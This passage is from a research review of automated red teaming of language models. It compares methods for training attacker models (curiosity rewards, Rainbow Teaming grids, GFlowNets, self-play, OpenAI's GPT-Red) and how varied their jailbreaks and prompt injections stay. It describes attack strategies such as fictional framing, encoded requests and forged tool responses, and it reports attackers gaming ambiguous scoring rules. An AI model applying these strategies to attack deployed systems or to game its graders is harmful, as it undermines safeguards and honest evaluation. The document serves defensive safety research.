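With the bonus, the attacker used screenplays, documentaries and training courses as well as crime novels, but it still placed a harmful request inside an innocent fictional or professional setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that it had varied the surface details of its attacks but not its strategy. They expect that a remedy will have to reward different strategies or meanings directly, because the reward for success gives the attacker no reason to look for alternatives to an attack that already works.

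Their comparison includes no untrained attacker, so it cannot show how much diversity the training removed. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) set out to reproduce the finding with that baseline included.

### Tava's measurements

Tava also used Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker. The defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller open model that learned during the experiment to refuse the attacks that had worked on it. The attacker's instructions contained no strategies or examples, and the attacker received a reward of 1 if a classifier judged the attack successful and 0 otherwise. The training used a KL weight of 0.005.

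Training ran for 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker was updated twice, and then the defender was updated once. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals. Tava ran the training three times with different random seeds, for a total of 110,592 training attacks.

After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 other goals. For each goal *b*, Tava calculated *d*(*b*, *u*), the mean cosine distance between the attacks written after update *u*, and compared the total with that of the untrained attacker:

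ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*(*b*, *u*) / Σ *d*(*b*, 0)

Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) is 1 if the attacker's attacks are as varied as before training and 0.75 if they have lost a quarter of their variety. Before starting, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced only if the whole 95% confidence interval for ADR lay below 0.75 and the attacker had become more successful. Success was measured as the share of the 26 goals on which the first attack worked against the original, untrained defender.

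| Run | Final ADR (95% interval) | Final ADR, matched for length | First-attack success, before and after | Hypothetical framing, share of successes after last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 4%, 85% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 0%, 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 0%, 77% | 32% |

All three runs met the criterion at the end. The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their variety while their success rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. By the last update, every attacker could achieve each of the 26 goals within eight attempts, compared with 15% to 23% of the goals before training. A developer looking only at those success rates would not have noticed the loss of variety.

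The decline followed an initial rise that varied in size between runs. In the first run, ADR jumped to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates, and in the third it hardly rose before falling. Checks after the fourth and eighth rounds did not meet the criterion in any run. Someone who measured diversity only once, early in training, could have concluded that reinforcement learning makes attackers more inventive.

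The cosine distance also depends on length. Even before training, pairs of longer attacks were closer together than pairs of shorter ones, and in two of the runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values rose to between 0.68 and 0.72. These values still show a loss, with intervals below 1, but every interval now extended past 0.75. Longer messages may account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the apparent narrowing.

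Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven types of strategy by matching each attack to the closest of seven short descriptions. Early in training, about half of the successful attacks asked for the forbidden content in another format, such as a list or a translation. By the end, 63% of them across the three runs used hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found the same tendency in attacks on a different target.

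But the runs differed much more in strategy than their ADR values suggest. The first attacker ended up relying on hypothetical framing for 79% of its successes. The third had the same final ADR to two decimal places, but its successes were spread over four families, with none above 32%. Judging by the labels, only the first run clearly collapsed in strategy, though the attacks within each run became more alike in meaning. The labels are crude because a program assigned them and each attack got only one, even if it combined two tricks. This evidence is therefore tentative, but it is a good reason not to read ADR as a measure of strategy.

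Tava acknowledges the experiment's weaknesses. The three runs share the same 26 goals, so their agreement reveals little about how the attackers would behave on other goals, and the larger test sets went unused. The decision to stop, partly for budget reasons, came after the 22nd update, when the intervals in all three runs were below the threshold. ADR fluctuated between updates (in the first run it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping at a low point makes the final numbers look more reliable than they are.

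Every run also used the same type of reward, which counted only success. Because every run also included a defender in training and four techniques for stabilising the updates, the experiment cannot show which of these caused the narrowing. Bullwinkel and colleagues provide a little evidence that a changing defender is not necessary, since their attackers settled on thrillers against a target that never changed. Training attackers on the same goals with and without a reward for variety would better show how much the reward matters.

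### High success from a single trick

An attack method can also be narrow by design. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a large collection of published attack methods against 20 models and, for GPT-5.2, reported diversity as well as success. Success is the share of goals on which a method worked, and diversity is the mean cosine distance between all its successful attacks.

| Method | How it attacks | Success on GPT-5.2 | Diversity |
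|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | several agents evolve attack code | 99.0% | 0.820 |
| Mousetrap | nested logic and disguise | 97.5% | 0.174 |
| PAIR | a model revises its attack after each reply | 38.5% | 0.787 |
| SeqAR | a genetic algorithm | 25.0% | 0.087 |
| CoA | a chain of messages | 15.5% | 0.651 |
| CipherChat | encoded requests | 14.5% | 0.055 |
| Rainbow Teaming | a search for varied attacks | 0.5% | below 0.001 |

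EvoSynth and Mousetrap are almost equally successful against GPT-5.2, but a developer would learn very different things from them. Mousetrap succeeded on 97.5% of goals with attacks that closely resembled each other. This is close to a universal jailbreak, one template that works on many requests, so its success rate mostly shows that GPT-5.2 had one serious weakness. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, which evidently lacked that weakness, Mousetrap's success rate was zero, while EvoSynth's was 74%.

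An attacker can be diverse but rarely succeed. CoA's successful attacks were fairly varied, but there were few of them. Wang and colleagues recommend using diverse methods to discover flaws and narrow ones to exploit known flaws, which seems sensible. EvoSynth's success rate on GPT-5.2 was only 1.5 percentage points higher than Mousetrap's, so a team that compared success rates alone would have had little reason to prefer it.

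These diversity scores are not comparable with Tava's. Tava measured distances between attacks on the same goal, whereas the *OpenRT* measure pools successful attacks on every goal, so differences in subject, such as hacking and drugs, also raise a method's score. A score as low as CipherChat's means that the fixed template makes up so much of each message that a change of subject adds little diversity.

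Rainbow Teaming's diversity score of 0 is surprising, since the method is designed to find varied attacks. Wang and colleagues explain that it produced virtually identical prompts for different requests. But the score may simply reflect too few successes. A success rate of 0.5% on HarmBench's 200 standard requests is one successful attack, which leaves no other to compare it with. The formula then requires dividing by zero, and software often records such a result as 0.

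The published numbers don't entirely fit the definition, so it is hard to be sure which explanation is right. HADES, a method that uses images, has a diversity of 0.604 on GPT-5.2 despite a success rate of zero, although diversity should be impossible to measure without successful attacks. Perhaps the calculation included some failed attacks, in which case Rainbow Teaming's prompts may really have been near-copies. Either way, Rainbow Teaming's score comes from one implementation tested against one target that it almost never broke, so it doesn't show that searching for variety fails to produce it.

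## Rewards and search methods that widen the range of attacks

Researchers have tried four main ways to stop attackers from repeating themselves: adding a reward for novelty, filling a grid of attack types, producing attacks in proportion to their success, and choosing the goals separately from the attacks. All four can raise measured diversity. But a developer needs a higher *c*, the chance that an attempt uses a strategy relevant to a particular flaw, and diversity scores can rise without *c* rising.

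### Rewards for novelty

Programs that learn by reinforcement often stop exploring too early. An established remedy is a "curiosity" bonus for reaching situations the program has not met before. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to attacks. Their attacker learns to maximise the average value of

*R*(*y*) − β·KL(π‖π₀) − λ₀·log π(*x*) + λ₁·*B*₁(*x*) + λ₂·*B*₂(*x*)

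Here *x* is the attack, *y* is the target's reply and *R*(*y*) is the judge's score for its toxicity. The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The third term rewards randomness, since −log π(*x*) is large for attacks the attacker rarely writes. The last two terms reward novelty. *B*₁ is the negative of the self-BLEU overlap between *x* and the attacks written so far in training, and *B*₂ is the negative of the sum of the cosine similarities between *x* and those earlier attacks. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

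Unlike the randomness term, the novelty terms depend on a record of past attacks. A random attacker can keep choosing among the same few tricks, but the novelty terms lower the reward for a trick each time the attacker repeats it, even if it always works. Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately and found that the randomness bonus slightly increased diversity of meaning but had no effect on diversity of wording. Raising the attacker's temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 also helped much less than the novelty terms did.

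The attacker was a small model, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Against another copy of GPT-2 that was continuing film reviews, it drew toxic replies about as often as an attacker trained without the novelty terms, but its attacks were much more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it drew toxic replies more often than the other attacker, and its attacks were again more varied.

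Meta had trained a Llama 2 chat model to avoid toxic output, and the model had given no toxic replies on a standard test. The curiosity-driven attacker still found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier scored as toxic. However, the examples in the paper's main text look harmless. One prompt asked what a child can do for a parent, and the target answered that children cannot provide any form of support. The classifier put the probability that this was toxic at 85%. Another prompt asked about playing college football, and the target denied that college football was a real activity (51%). In these cases the attacker had found errors in the classifier, though a developer might still like to know about such odd replies. A novelty reward can encourage this because it gives a bonus for each new way of fooling the classifier.

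*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same kind of reward on the same Llama 2 model, with Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, as the judge. The attacker wrote no successful prompts during training. The change of judge may explain the different result, since Llama Guard is unlikely to flag a remark about college football. About 63% of attacks from the paper's own method succeeded, but their mean cosine distance was 0.68, compared with 0.85 for the failed attacks. Ranking the two methods by diversity alone would therefore have favored the one that never succeeded.

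This can happen because the formula adds the terms together. If a familiar attack scores 0.4 for toxicity and gets no novelty bonus, while a harmless new sentence scores zero and gets a bonus of 0.5, the attacker receives a higher reward for the harmless sentence. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to tune the novelty weights to keep them from dominating, and that the right values may depend on the model and the task.

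### Filling a grid of attack types

Another approach is to list the types of attack in advance and search for a good example of each. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, does this with quality-diversity search, a technique from evolutionary computing. It uses a grid with ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack.

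At every step, the program picks a stored attack at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current attack is weak. A language model rewrites the stored attack, first to fit the chosen cell's risk category and then to fit its style. The program discards the new attack if its wording is too close to the original. Otherwise, the target model answers the new attack, and a judge model compares the answer with the one the cell's current attack produced. The program keeps whichever attack drew the less safe answer in the cell.

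This method does not train the attacker, so a reward cannot narrow its range of attacks. However well a role-play attack works, it can occupy only the role-play cells. A prompt that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another, so attacks can also spread between cells. Samvelyan and colleagues found that the search did worse when it rewrote attacks only within their own cells, or when it wrote each attack from scratch.

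After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored attacks drew unsafe replies from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, as judged by GPT-4. The search selected these attacks over an average of 20 iterations per cell, so 92% is not the success rate of an ordinary attempt.

Rainbow Teaming also does not fully verify its labels. The program assigns the cell before the model writes the attack, which Samvelyan and colleagues considered an advantage because no classifier was needed to categorize the attack afterwards. Their GPT-4 score did not depend on the categories, and a second score, from Llama Guard, checked the risk category but not the style. A plain request could therefore be stored under "word play" and make the collection look more varied than it was.

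Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, built the check into the reward. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells, and they train attackers to write for any cell on request. If the program asks for category *c* and style *s*, the reward for attack *x* is the average, over the target's replies *y*, of

*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) · *P*(*s* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*)

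The reward is the product of three factors: the probability, according to a judge, that the reply falls in the requested category; the probability that the attack has the requested style; and the toxicity score. Suppose an attacker has to use slang but falls back on role play. If the category probability is 0.8, the style probability is only 0.1, and the toxicity score is 0.9, the reward is 0.072. If the attack did use slang and had a style probability of 0.9, with the other scores unchanged, the reward would be 0.648.

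Wang and colleagues also split the work among four attackers, each responsible for two or three of the styles. Every 400 training steps, the attackers take turns receiving the remaining style that each produces most often. This makes one very successful style less likely to crowd out the others. The program also stores past attacks separately for each cell, so the attackers keep practising the rarer combinations.

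The four attackers filled 96% to 98% of the grid against three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The next best was an attacker trained as a GFlowNet (described below), which filled 74% to 80%. Ordinary reinforcement learning filled 58% to 68%, and Rainbow Teaming, with a judge now assigning the labels, filled 40% to 66%.

These coverage figures count a cell as filled even if the attack in it fails. A second measure, the QD-Score, adds up the toxicity of the best attack in every cell and has a maximum of 154. Dividing it by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.62 for the specialised attackers against Google's Gemma 2 and 0.67 for the GFlowNet attacker. On the other two targets, the specialists averaged 0.69 and 0.86, while the GFlowNet attacker averaged 0.70 and 0.82. The specialists' higher total therefore came mostly from filling more cells, some of which may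 have been hard ones, and only a little from stronger attacks.

GPT-4.1 labelled the styles during both training and scoring, so the attackers might have learned its quirks instead of the styles. To test this, Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the finished attacks. The specialists' QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10% but stayed higher than those of the other trained attackers on every target, so it is unlikely that the specialists had only learned GPT-4.1's quirks.

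But a grid designed by hand cannot reveal categories that its designers left out. The 11 styles include hypotheticals, emotional manipulation and uncommon dialects, but not encoded requests or attacks spread over several messages, both of which appeared in the OpenRT comparison. The style judge has to choose one of the 11 labels, so it would give any other kind of attack the label that seemed closest. If its cell already held a more toxic attack, the final collection would leave the new one out. The attackers' instructions also require a one-line question without special characters, which rules out many strategies before training starts.

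Coverage of 98% therefore describes how thoroughly the attackers explored a list that people had written. For flaws that need an unlisted strategy, *c* may be as low as before. Wang and colleagues note that other lists of styles would change the scores, but they leave that effect to future work. A grid is still a good way to check that a tester has not missed something already known, since a weak or empty cell shows where to look next.

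### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the highest average reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different objective, which is to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*

*Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The attacker still generates the most effective attacks most often, but an attack that works two-thirds as often as another remains two-thirds as common. Lee and colleagues were the first to train red-teaming attackers this way.

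The three strategies from the previous section show what difference this makes, and also how easily the benefit disappears:

| Strategy | Success rate | Share in proportion to reward | Share if rewards are raised to the tenth power | Share if A has ten times as many wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| B | 50% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| C | 40% | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

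Plain proportional sampling has an average success rate of 51%, compared with 59% for the attacker that used A in 92% of its attempts. But it raises C's share from less than 1% to 27%, so a batch of 100 attacks is almost certain to include C. These shares don't depend on how often the original model used each strategy, so an attacker that reached this objective would use a good strategy often even if the original model had hardly ever used it.

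In practice, researchers do not use the plain success rate as the reward. Lee and colleagues used

*R*(*x*) = exp((1/β) · average of log *p*(toxic | *x*, *y*)) · π₀(*x*)^(1/γ)

The first factor is roughly the judge's toxicity score raised to the power 1/β. The experiments used values of β from 0.01 to 1. With β at 0.1, scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give the shares in the fourth column, which restores most of the concentration. The second factor favours text to which the original model assigns high probability. This discourages gibberish but also brings back a preference for whatever that model already tended to write.

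The last column shows that even with a perfect choice of β, an attacker that matches its objective exactly can still produce mostly variations of one idea. A GFlowNet samples individual attacks in proportion to their rewards, so each strategy's share is proportional to the summed rewards of all its wordings. If there are ten times as many ways to tell a story as to use either of the other tricks, stories make up 87% of the attacks.

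Training is difficult because nobody can add up the rewards of every possible attack. The program therefore learns an estimate of *Z* alongside the attacker, and for each attack it tries to reduce

(log *Z* + log π(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

This is zero when π(*x*) equals *R*(*x*)/*Z*. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model with safety training, only 11.57% of the resulting attacks succeeded. Lee and colleagues suspected that the attacker received too little reward to learn from because most attacks on a safety-trained model fail.

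Their solution was a second stage, which they call smoothing. They took the first-stage prompts that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, giving each prompt equal weight. This took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first stage in one experiment. It raised the success rate on Gemma-2b-it to 85.16%. The success rate is the share of generated prompts that drew a reply the judge considered toxic.

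Lee and colleagues then tried the prompts written for Gemma-2b-it on ten other models. Ordinary reinforcement learning had reached a 98.45% success rate on the original target with almost identical prompts. These prompts failed completely on nine of the ten new models and succeeded 91% of the time on the other. The smoothed GFlowNet's prompts worked on all ten, at rates between 23% and 77%. The researchers also trained copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse the attacks each method found. The copy trained on the smoothed GFlowNet's attacks resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, while none of the other copies could resist the smoothed GFlowNet's attacks.

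These are better tests of useful variety than cosine distance, because attacks that differ only in wording would probably not do so well on them. But they don't show that the attacker found new strategies. The sample attacks that Lee and colleagues use to illustrate their reward are direct requests on different subjects, such as fraud and drugs. A wide range of subjects could account for much of the result.

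GFlowNet attackers can also collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame errors in the estimate of *Z*, random variation in the judge's scores, and judges that give nonsense a toxicity score of 0.2 or 0.3 when it should get zero. Their method removes *Z* by comparing attacks in pairs. For attacks *x*₁ and *x*₂, it reduces

[log(π(*x*₁)/π(*x*₂)) − log(*R*(*x*₁)/*R*(*x*₂))]²

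If one attack has a reward of 0.6 and another 0.4, the first should be 1.5 times as common, whatever *Z* is. The method also skips pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may be noise. It gives no reward to a prompt whose least likely words are too improbable. With these changes, the number of unique attacks rose from 17 to 134, and 92% of attacks succeeded.

The filter for improbable words removes nonsense that the judge misclassifies, but it would also remove strange text that does break the target. Some well-known attacks look like gibberish, so an attacker trained with this filter is less likely to find flaws of that kind.

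In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, an August 2026 study from the Turkish telecoms company Turkcell, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues tested the two-stage method by using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to attack a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. They sent each attack to the target five times and counted it as successful if the average toxicity score was above 0.5. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the success rate was 8% and the mean cosine similarity between attacks was 0.62. Adding the GFlowNet and smoothing stages raised success to 79% and lowered similarity to 0.54. Success rose without any loss of variety, which is the opposite of what Tava found when training on success alone.

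But 0.54 is still a high similarity, as Ozcam and colleagues concede, though they argue that the toxicity of the results makes up for it. That may be true for a team that wants many working attacks, but more successes of a familiar kind do not reveal the flaws that only an unfamiliar attack would expose. The samples printed in the paper are mostly plain requests that differ in subject, even though the researchers had added 600 examples of manipulation to the training data. In the Turkish version of the experiment, the attacks resembled each other more, and their success rate fell substantially when the researchers moved from the 4-billion-parameter target to a larger model from the same family. The English attacks kept their high success rate.

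### Choosing goals separately from attacks

Much of the variety in these experiments comes from the attacks' goals. Beutel and colleagues produced varied goals easily by having a language model write them, along with the judge's question for each one, so they could focus the attacker's training on methods. The model also wrote an example attack for each goal, which did not have to work.

They then trained the attacker to make five attempts at each goal in sequence. After each attempt, the attacker learns whether it succeeded and whether it was too similar to its earlier ones. The reward is a product of several scores:

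reward = success × resemblance to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The resemblance score applies only to the first attempt and keeps the attacker close to its assigned subject. The difference score applies to later attempts and equals 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a failed attack gets almost no reward, however original it is. This fixes a flaw in the curiosity reward, which let novelty make up for failure.

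Beutel and colleagues changed how they measured the difference between attacks so that they rewarded new methods rather than new subjects. They identified the directions in which the goals' embedding vectors varied and removed those directions from the attacks' vectors before comparing the attacks. They call the remainder the attack's style.

They tested attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives their jailbreak results, averaged over ten attempts per goal. A moderation classifier judged whether each attempt succeeded, except in the last column, which uses the question written for the attacker's own goal.

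| Training | Diversity of meaning | Style diversity | Success, by the moderation classifier | Success at the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

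The diversity scores improve from the first row to the last, while the success rate falls moderately. But the last column shows that the attacks had largely stopped addressing their assigned goals, because it was easier to elicit a reply on any subject that the moderation classifier would flag. A developer who gave the attacker 100 different goals would get many successes but learn very little about most of the goals.

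This problem did not arise with prompt injection, where success was measured only by the question for each goal. The base model, prompted with one example, succeeded in 2% of attempts. The trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42%, with almost the same diversity of meaning. The method clearly worked here, in the sense that one attacker could pursue hundreds of unrelated goals.

It is less clear whether the attacker rewarded for style found different ways of pursuing these goals. When the goal was to make the target state the capital of Australia, its first attempt politely asked for the answer at the beginning of the reply. Its tenth made nearly the same request and added "let's flex this A!!" The style measure covers everything left after the goal is removed, so a change in slang or punctuation can raise the score, as can a change in strategy. Beutel and colleagues had already found that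 attackers could increase their diversity by adding arbitrary text, which is why the reward includes a score for brevity. They also observed that the curiosity-trained attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their higher scores.

The difference score also misses repetition across goals, because it compares an attack only with earlier attempts in the same sequence. An attacker could learn five approaches, use them in turn on every goal and earn the full reward each time, although a tester would have seen all five after reading the results for two goals.

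### A general-purpose attacker

In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA took the separation of goals from attacks further in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They wanted an attacker that could pursue a goal it had never trained on, given only a description in ordinary language. For each goal, a large Qwen model writes about 100 specific examples, 20 ways to disguise the request and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. The attacker, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, receives one example and one disguise at a time and writes an attack that combines them.

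The training goals were mostly insults, threats and other offensive content. On new requests of these kinds, the best attacker succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 34% for the same model without training. On kinds of goals it had not seen, including malware and code that imports nonexistent software packages, its average success rate was 29%, compared with 21% for the untrained model. The training helped with unfamiliar goals only to a limited extent, and success on some of them peaked before training ended. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the attacker was becoming too specialised in its training goals.

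Writing the goals automatically also caused some failures unrelated to the target. For some unfamiliar goals, the process changed the description so much that the attacker pursued one goal while the final test checked for another. Both the trained and the untrained model then scored zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the target was robust.

The list of disguises resembles one side of a grid, except that a language model wrote it. This saves work and can cover subjects that the researchers know little about. But the attacks tended to follow the disguise in the prompt, so their variety depends on the disguises the larger model lists, and language models tend to give typical answers to open-ended requests. On average, successful attacks from the best trained attackers were slightly less diverse than those from the untrained model.

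Padmakumar and colleagues then added a diversity term to the reward, which favored attacks with a low average cosine similarity to a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model. In one setting, with Qwen3-8B as both target and judge and one pass through the training data, this slightly reduced success on the training goals but improved it on unfamiliar ones. The successful attacks also became more diverse than the untrained model's. In the setting that had worked best without the term, with Gemma 3 as target and judge and three passes through the data, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

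They could not explain the collapse. They had given success and diversity equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other combinations. The added diversity term may have contributed because, like the curiosity reward, it can reward a failed attack for being different. An attacker could also game the fixed reference set by repeating one unusual trick, since the reward measures distance from the untrained model's attacks, not distance between the attacker's new ones.

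The attacker evidently did not do that in the successful setting, because the attacks also became less similar to each other. But Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks and could not identify any new features that the diversity term had added. They ran each setting only once, so the improvement on unfamiliar goals could be due to chance.

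## Training an attacker against defenders that improve

Self-play doesn't require anyone to define in advance what counts as a different attack, as novelty rewards and grids do. The attacker is rewarded for succeeding, but the defender trains at the same time, so an attack that works now may soon stop working, and the attacker then has to find another.

### One round of self-play

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red in rounds. At the start of each round, a program picks a task, such as finding a document among a company's files, and a defender to carry it out. It also picks a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address, and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as a search result. The attacker then tests and revises its drafts, as in the PIN game, and submits a final version.

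The program then checks whether the attack follows the rules. An attack that breaks them earns no reward, even if it would have worked. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and lets the defender continue from that point. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the injected instruction. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the instruction and finishing its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

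The three invented strategies from the section on repetition show why training against a defender that improves should help. With β at 0.05, the optimal attacker used A in 92% of its attempts. Suppose the defender learns to resist A, and A's success rate drops from 60% to 5%. By the same formula, the optimal attacker now uses B in 92% of its attempts and C in 8%. It is just as narrow as before, but it favors a different strategy. If the defender then learns to resist B and C equally well, even a very rare strategy can become common. Suppose a fourth strategy, D, works 40% of the time, and the original model used it once in a thousand attempts. While A, B and C still worked, D's optimal share would have been about 3 in 100,000. Once the defender resists all three, it is about one half.

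This is an advantage over training against a fixed target, but only if the attacker still sometimes produces D. If the earlier rounds have made D very rare, the attacker may never produce it again and so never learn that it works.

Training can also cycle through the same few attacks. A defender that learns to resist C may forget how to resist A, so the attacker can return to A instead of finding D. Both models would keep changing, and the attacker's success rate would rise and fall as if it were finding new attacks, even though it was only reusing three. Tava's experiment shows that a learning defender does not guarantee varied attacks, since the attackers lost more than a third of their variety while the defender was training against them.

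### One model on both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which preceded GPT-Red, used a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a plain request and rewrites it to get past the defender, which then answers the rewritten request. In both roles, the model first writes reasoning that its opponent cannot see. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if it makes one of these look so harmful that the defender refuses it.

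Liu and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. A reward model scores each of the defender's replies from −1 to 1, with a flat refusal scoring zero. The defender tries to maximize this score, and the attacker tries to minimize it. According to the theorem, if they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe.

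The defender can score zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium cannot be negative. If any prompt drew a reply with a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

The second step assumes that the attacker would find any prompt that works, but automated red teamers cannot be relied on to do this. Two models can stop improving because the attacker fails to find attacks that would still work, and this may look the same as equilibrium. The guarantee also depends on how well the reward model measures safety. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice.

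Their experiments are more informative. They compared self-play with training an attacker against a fixed defender, and had GPT-4o sort the resulting attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with self-play. Counting tactics measures strategy directly, so it is better evidence than a change in cosine distance, but the self-play attacker still rarely or never used most of the 35 tactics.

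The attacker trained against the fixed defender also strayed from its task. Only about 60% of its rewritten requests kept the harmful or harmless intent of the original, and it kept returning to disinformation campaigns whatever the original request was.

Training against a defender that improves was not enough by itself to keep attacks diverse, though. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play, the attacks became the least diverse of all, below even those from the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Private reasoning may partly explain why their self-play attackers kept their variety when Tava's did not, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

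Self-play also produced better defenders. The original 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave harmful replies 74% of the time to disguised harmful requests from the same collection as the starting requests. Training on a fixed set of attacks reduced this to 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. The gain was much smaller against X-Teaming, an attack method that plans a conversation over several turns. Its success rate fell from 76% to 66%. The self-play attacker had sent only single messages, so the defender had never faced a multi-turn attack during self-play.

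### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI had already been training attackers with reinforcement learning. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that searched for attacks on the company's browser agent. GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, was far larger. Wallace and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. They call this the largest documented safety training run. They also mixed in some of OpenAI's ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay good at following instructions and writing code.

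Most of the training scenarios were ordinary agent tasks that OpenAI already used to train its products, with an opening added for the attacker. The defender might be browsing the web, reading email, calling a customer's software or editing code. GPT-Red could change one tool response, such as the text of a web page, or a small number of unimportant files, but it could not change the user's instructions. It usually saw the user's latest message and the original content its attack would replace or alter. In some scenarios it had to deliver the attack as an image, and in one of these it produced a convincing coffee supplier's receipt with a malicious web address on it.

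GPT-Red could test drafts on the defender and write programs in a terminal, and it learned to combine the two. In one example, it wrote a short program that sent five versions of an attack to the defender five times each and counted the answers. GPT-Red then submitted a version that had worked all five times.

An attacker this capable will also find uninformative ways to win. Programs and language models therefore checked each attack against the rules, such as the required format or maximum length of a forged tool response. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues added two filters. One rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden information and only asked the defender to translate or reword it. The other rejected messages that no real user would plausibly send.

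These checks did not catch everything. In one game, the system message banned emoji and pictograms, and an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the scoring program counted Chinese characters as violations. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules like this one. The second jailbreak filter, like Stable-GFlowNet's filter for improbable words, may discard attacks that would have worked.

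### From one defender to nine

To study the training itself, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on games like the one with the secret PIN. The attacker's success rate against a learning defender repeatedly rose, then dipped as the defender learned to resist the latest trick. The same curve would appear if the two models were cycling through the same attacks and defenses, so the researchers also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, which is good evidence that the attacker was adding to its skills.

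Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained without a learning defender were good against the model they had trained on, worse against others, and more likely to collapse into one style of attack. Liu and colleagues had found the same at a much smaller scale. But Wallace and colleagues also found that self-play against one defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. They report both findings in a few sentences and publish no measurements for either.

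To fix this, they trained the attacker against many defenders, preferably ones that resist different kinds of attack. Suppose one defender is weak against trick A and another against trick B. An attacker that always uses A now fails half the time, so it does better if it probes each defender before choosing a trick. If one trick works on every defender, however, adding more defenders does not help, because the attacker can use that trick every time without probing.

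In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed weights. They then tried the attacks that had succeeded against each defender on the other eight, and many did not transfer well. They concluded that the attacker had learned to inspect its opponent and find a weakness specific to that opponent.

That is probably part of the explanation, but imperfect transfer has other causes. Some defenders may have been more robust than others, so an attack that worked on a weak one failed on a strong one. Two attacks can also use the same strategy with wording tuned to different models, in which case neither will transfer. Counting strategies per defender, as Liu and colleagues did, would have separated these explanations. The nine defenders were also frozen, so the experiment shows the effect of having several opponents, not of having opponents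 that improve.

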